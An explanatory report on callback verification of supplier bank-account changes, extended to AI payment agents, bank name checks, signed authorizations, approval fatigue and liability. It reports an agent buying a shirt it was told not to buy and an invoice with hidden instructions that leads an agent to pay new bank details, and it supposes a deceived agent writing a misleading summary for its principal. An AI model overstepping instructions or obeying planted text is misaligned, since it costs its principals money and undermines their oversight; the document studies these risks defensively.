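Payment records can show that the glove supplier's account number has changed, but not whether the supplier changed it. The hospital's staff can find out by asking the supplier. In callback verification, they use contact details the hospital already had, to make sure they reach the real supplier.

### Confirming a new bank account

Suppose an email in the glove supplier's name gives the hospital a new account number. A careful procedure would go as follows.

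1. The clerk who receives the email puts the change on hold and leaves the old account in the supplier record.
2. A second employee looks up the supplier's phone number as it stood before the email arrived, and checks that nobody has changed it recently.
3. That employee calls the number, asks whether the supplier has changed banks, and asks for the new account number.
4. The employee compares the answer with the email and writes down the number called, where it came from, the time and who answered.
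5. Another person approves the change in the supplier record.
6. The hospital notifies the supplier's existing contacts before the next payment run.

Most of the protection comes from the rule in step 2 that the phone number must come from an earlier record, never from the request. A thief who writes the email also chooses the phone number in it, so a clerk who calls that number will hear the thief confirm the account. To answer a call to the number on record, the thief would have to take over the supplier's phone line or tamper with the hospital's record, and both are much harder than writing an email.

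The other steps prevent mistakes in carrying out the rule. Ulster Bank warns customers not to assume that a colleague has already made the call, and not to hang up before confirming the account details. Trustpair's *What Are Call Back Procedures?*, a guide from a company that sells payment verification, advises against reading out part of the account number and asking whether it is right, because that encourages the contact to say yes. Barclays also tells customers to have the contact read the details back, and never to rely on an incoming call.

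Organizations differ on which contact details count as independent. UW System (2019), which runs Wisconsin's public universities, lists methods its staff may and may not use. The last column adds what a thief would need to defeat each one.

| Method | Allowed? | What a thief would need |
|---|---|---|
| Call the number in the supplier record | Yes | Control of the supplier's phone, or an earlier change to the record |
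| Email the address in the supplier record | Yes | Control of the supplier's mailbox, or an earlier change to the record |
| Use the contact details on an invoice paid before the request | Yes | Control of the supplier's phone or mailbox |
| Call a number found through a search engine | Yes | A convincing false website |
| Call the number on the invoice that has the new details | No | Only the false invoice |
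| Reply to the email, or call the number in it | No | Only the email |

### When the thief already controls a contact

UW System's second method uses an address from an earlier record, but it would still have failed against the thieves in the SEC's investigation who controlled suppliers' real mailboxes. A phone call would probably have worked. The hospital should therefore confirm a change through a different channel from the one that carried the request.

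A thief may also control the phone line, for example by persuading the phone company to forward the supplier's calls. The callback then reaches the thief, and even a well-trained clerk has no way to tell. Contacting a second person at the supplier on a separate number helps, since the thief would have to take over both numbers. Notifying every known contact and then waiting a few days also helps, because the real supplier might notice and object.

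A thief can also change the supplier's phone number in the hospital's records before asking for a change of bank account. The first request seems harmless because it involves no money. When the bank request arrives a month later, the clerk follows the rule, calls the number on record and reaches the thief. Trustpair advises staff to verify any recent change to the phone number first, and Barclays advises a call for requests to amend contact details as well as bank details. A hospital that requires callbacks only for new bank accounts remains exposed to this fraud. It also needs to keep old phone numbers on record so that staff can call them to verify a change.

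Using a search engine is the weakest of UW System's approved methods. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes how fraudsters set up copies of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley's website after the brand lost it. In June, a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of these copies in its answers to shoppers. An agent that searched the web for a supplier's phone number could find a thief's number in the same way.

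A cloned voice threatens a callback less than it threatened Arup's employee, who relied on recognizing colleagues. The hospital's clerk has probably never heard the voice of the person who answers at the glove company. The clerk trusts the call because it reached the supplier's own line, which a thief can't fake with voice-cloning software. Cloning matters more if staff accept incoming calls, or if the thief has also taken over the line and the clerk knows the supplier's bookkeeper.

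A callback doesn't protect the hospital if a dishonest bookkeeper at the supplier gives out a personal account number. The hospital calls the right company, but the same bookkeeper answers and confirms the number.

### What a call is worth

The value of a call is the loss it prevents on average:

share of changes that are fraudulent × share of frauds that a call catches × amount at stake

Suppose 0.2% of changes are fraudulent, a call catches 90% of those, and each fraudulent change would cost $120,000 if it went through. A call is then worth up to 0.002 × 0.9 × $120,000 = $216. All three figures are assumptions, although $120,000 is close to the FBI's average of $123,000 per complaint in 2025.

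| Situation | Frauds caught | Amount at stake | Value of a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 90% | $120,000 | $216 |
| Thieves control the contact in half the cases | 45% | $120,000 | $108 |
| Staff call the number in the request | Near 0% | $120,000 | Near $0 |
| One glove payment | 90% | $4,800 | $8.64 |
| Five weekly glove payments | 90% | $24,000 | $43.20 |

A call that takes $20 of staff time is well worth the money under the starting assumptions but seems too expensive for one glove payment. The last row is a better guide for the glove supplier, because a changed account redirects every payment until somebody notices. The calculation leaves out the cost to honest suppliers of waiting longer for their money. It also treats all stolen money as lost, though banks sometimes recover part of it.

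If 0.2% of requests were fraudulent, staff would make about 500 calls for each fraudulent one. A hospital with 100 change requests a year would receive a fraudulent one about every five years, so a clerk who quietly stopped calling would probably see no bad result for a long time.

### Name checks and bank monitoring

Banks can automate part of the check. Under the UK's Confirmation of Payee, which large banks introduced in 2020, the sender's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name the sender entered belongs to the account. The sender sees a match, a close match or no match. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check, and The Payments Association says this requirement covers both standard and instant transfers. Business customers may opt out for batch payments, which hospitals use to pay most of their bills.

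A bank's name check stops a thief who uses an account in an unrelated person's name, unless the thief has prepared an excuse for the mismatch. It would not have stopped Evaldas Rimasauskas, whose Latvian company had the same name as the real manufacturer. A callback would probably have exposed that scheme, because the payer would have asked the real manufacturer whether the account was its own.

US banks have no general duty to check that the name on a transfer matches the name on the receiving account. Under Citi's online user agreement, the receiving bank may pay by account number even if the account doesn't belong to the named person. Citi may also phone a customer before acting on a transfer, but according to the agreement, its security procedures are meant to verify authorization, not to detect errors in the instructions. Such a call works against someone who has stolen a clerk's password,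 but a clerk who believes a false notice will sincerely confirm the payment.

Nacha writes the rules for the ACH network, through which US companies pay many of their suppliers. Its new fraud-monitoring rules took effect in two stages in March and June 2026. Banks and businesses that send payments must have risk-based procedures for identifying payments that someone obtained under false pretenses, such as a lie about who owns an account. Receiving banks must also monitor incoming payments. That may be the more useful change, since the receiving bank can see the account's history, which exposed the theft from the city in Oregon. The rules don't require anyone to screen each payment individually.

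The effect of these measures on invoice fraud is hard to isolate. Banks usually introduce several defenses around the same time, and thieves can switch to accounts with matching names. Nacha's rules have not yet been fully in force for a year.

### Whom an agent asks

An agent that receives a notice of new bank details could contact the supplier, ask its principal, or rely on a signed record of what the principal authorized, and each of these checks establishes different facts.

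| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent contacts the supplier through earlier details | Whoever controls those details confirmed the account | Whether a thief controls them |
| Agent asks its principal | The principal agreed to what the screen showed | Whether the account belongs to the supplier |
| Signed authorization | The holder of a key approved these exact terms, and nobody has altered them since | Whether the holder understood them, and whether the account belongs to the supplier |

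Only the first method involves asking somebody who knows the answer. It depends on the same rule as a human callback, so ordinary software should select the phone number from a record that the agent can't edit. If the agent selects the number itself, a thief's email or a third party's skill could influence its choice. An AI agent may also answer the call for the supplier, and its confirmation is worth little unless it checks the supplier's own bank records.

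Asking the principal works well against planted instructions. If an email tells the agent to forward the whole mailbox, the finance director knows whether anyone at the hospital wanted that. But the director doesn't know the glove supplier's account number, so they can't confirm a change to its bank details. They can refuse the change or tell the agent to call the supplier.

### Signed records of what the principal authorized

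A digital signature is a code that someone computes from a document with a secret key. Others can use it to check which key signed the document and whether the text has changed since. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies such signatures to purchases by agents. In the version Google first published, the user signs either an exact purchase or, if they won't be present for the purchase, conditions that the agent must meet.

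Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) illustrates the problem with a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the AI company has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The shop accepted a valid access token that the user may have approved weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never left the AI company's systems.

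According to Fortune, solving this requires a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task, with limits specific to that task. The records must also connect across companies and show any later alteration, and a system must check each action before it happens. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

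Signed records would help settle the dispute over the shirt, because the user never authorized a purchase. They help less with a false supplier notice. Suppose the hospital's finance director signs an authorization to pay the glove supplier up to $5,000 a week. If the agent believes a thief's email and changes the account, the $4,800 payment is still within the signed limit. If the authorization named the exact account, as in the design by Gong and colleagues, the payment to the thief would fail until someone signed a new authorization. That person would need to know whether the new account was genuine.

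Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a record of granted authority can't establish that an approver understood the decision or that the supplier delivered anything. Their prototype handled delivery separately, and in all four tests where the payment went through but the service never arrived, it did not mark the transaction as complete. A delivery check would not expose the redirected glove payment, because the gloves did arrive.

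### How people treat repeated approval requests

Asking the principal and requiring a signature both depend on a person reading before agreeing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

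Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. The 97% alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve those too. Users may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they see a danger. Still, a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests turned off.

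A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews commands in place of the user.

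| Who blocked the dangerous command | Number, of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 937 | 89.0% |
| At least one of them | 943 | 89.6% |

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, so adding the human check to the classifier would have caught only about 5% of its misses.

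Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval would have had no consequences for them. Low stakes alone don't explain the decline within sessions as easily, because the stakes were the same at the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, so its false alarm rate there is unknown.

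The classifier may not work as well on bank details, because a thief's account number looks like any other, whereas a command that deletes a database is obviously dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems that run live services.

The number of approval requests a hospital sends its staff may matter more than how they are worded. If it makes 100,000 payments a year and asks one person to approve each of them, that person gets about 400 requests every working day. If it asks only about changes to suppliers' bank accounts, and there are 100 of those a year, the same person gets about two requests a week and has time to call each supplier. Fixed limits on payees and amounts can cover many of the other payments.

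### Confirmations written by a deceived agent

Even when confirmation requests are rare and people read them carefully, a request can still mislead if the agent writing it has already believed the thief. Suppose the glove supplier's email address ends in ".com" and the thief writes from a similar address ending in ".co". The agent overlooks the difference and asks the finance director, "The glove supplier has changed banks. Update its account so that Thursday's payment arrives on time?" The director doesn't see the address and reads the thief's claim as a statement of fact from the hospital's own software.

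This can happen even with a loyal agent, because it summarizes what it believes and leaves out details that seem unimportant, including the ones that might have made a person suspicious. Asking the agent to explain its reasoning may only make the same mistake more persuasive.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw the real text of the dangerous command and still approved it 86% of the time. A person who sees only a reassuring summary would probably do no better.

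The payment software could write the confirmation instead, from records that neither the agent nor the sender can change. It might show:

- the old and new account numbers, and the country of each bank
- the sender's full address, and whether the hospital has received email from it before
- the date on which anyone last changed the supplier's phone number
- whether the phone log contains a call to the earlier number, and which account number the supplier stated

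The last item should also control the approve button, so that nobody can accept a new account before the call is made. The director would then confirm that staff had followed the procedure, which a director can judge, rather than guess whether an account number is genuine.

### Who bears the loss

RUSI gives the example of a very small British business that lets an agent pay invoices below £1,000. A fraudster hides instructions in an invoice telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. UK rules offer two ways to get the money back, but neither clearly applies.

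Banks must refund unauthorized payments. Under regulations from 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, but the payer can consent in advance. The bank can therefore argue that the business consented when it put the agent in charge of its invoices. The business can reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not to obey text hidden in a document. RUSI points out that authority to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts is narrower than freedom to choose who receives the money, and that the rules are unclear on which of these a customer grants by setting up an agent.

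The second covers authorized push payment fraud, in which a victim is tricked into sending money. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, explains that the sending bank or payment company must usually reimburse the victim, up to £85,000, and then splits the cost equally with the receiving bank or payment company. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, so a larger company would get nothing from it. Its definition requires a fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only software. If the owner had approved the payment after reading the agent's mistaken summary, the case would fit the definition much better, even though the human check had failed.

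In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses from many unauthorized payments, though the banking trade group CBA considers it uncertain how the Act applies to payments made by AI agents. The Act doesn't protect businesses. State laws generally hold a business responsible for a wire transfer order, even one sent by a thief, if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the business and the bank had agreed on.

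In November 2026 Citi added a section to its terms that cautions customers against using third-party agents. If a customer gives one access anyway, Citi treats whatever the agent does as authorized, even if it conflicts with the customer's instructions. This doesn't apply where the law provides otherwise, so consumer protections may still apply. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase are also restricting agents' access. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

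Several proposals would shift the loss elsewhere. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That rule would cover the unwanted shirt, and probably the hidden text in RUSI's invoice. Whether it would cover a plain false notice of new bank details is less clear, because an agent deceived by such a notice is still trying to do what its principal asked.

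Freshfields suggests that regulators might extend the UK reimbursement scheme's approach to agents, and warns that banks' and payment companies' total exposure could be large because agents can authorize payments so quickly. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues, by contrast, that the law already leaves too much of the loss with users and payment companies, while the developers of AI systems often escape strict liability, which applies without proof of fault. Contracts may not settle who bears the loss. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* warns that each company involved in a payment may describe itself in its contracts as a limited technical intermediary and place responsibility on someone else.

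Who bears the loss also affects who takes precautions. The hospital would have less reason to spend $20 on a call if banks reimbursed every victim, and AI companies would have less reason to make their agents harder to deceive if the hospital always bore the loss. The loss could instead fall on whichever party skipped a reasonable check, such as the callback, the name check or a safeguard in the agent's software. That would reward precautions but lead to more disputes and slower refunds than a fixed split.

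The British government has not settled the question. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, reports that the Treasury consulted on whether existing concepts of authentication, consent and liability still work for payments by agents. The consultation closed on October 6, 2026. Travers Smith reports that the new rules are apparently meant to take effect by the end of 2028, but thinks that date could slip. Pinsent Masons reports that, in a separate plan, the Treasury gave high priority to a framework that would clearly assign accountability when agents transact.
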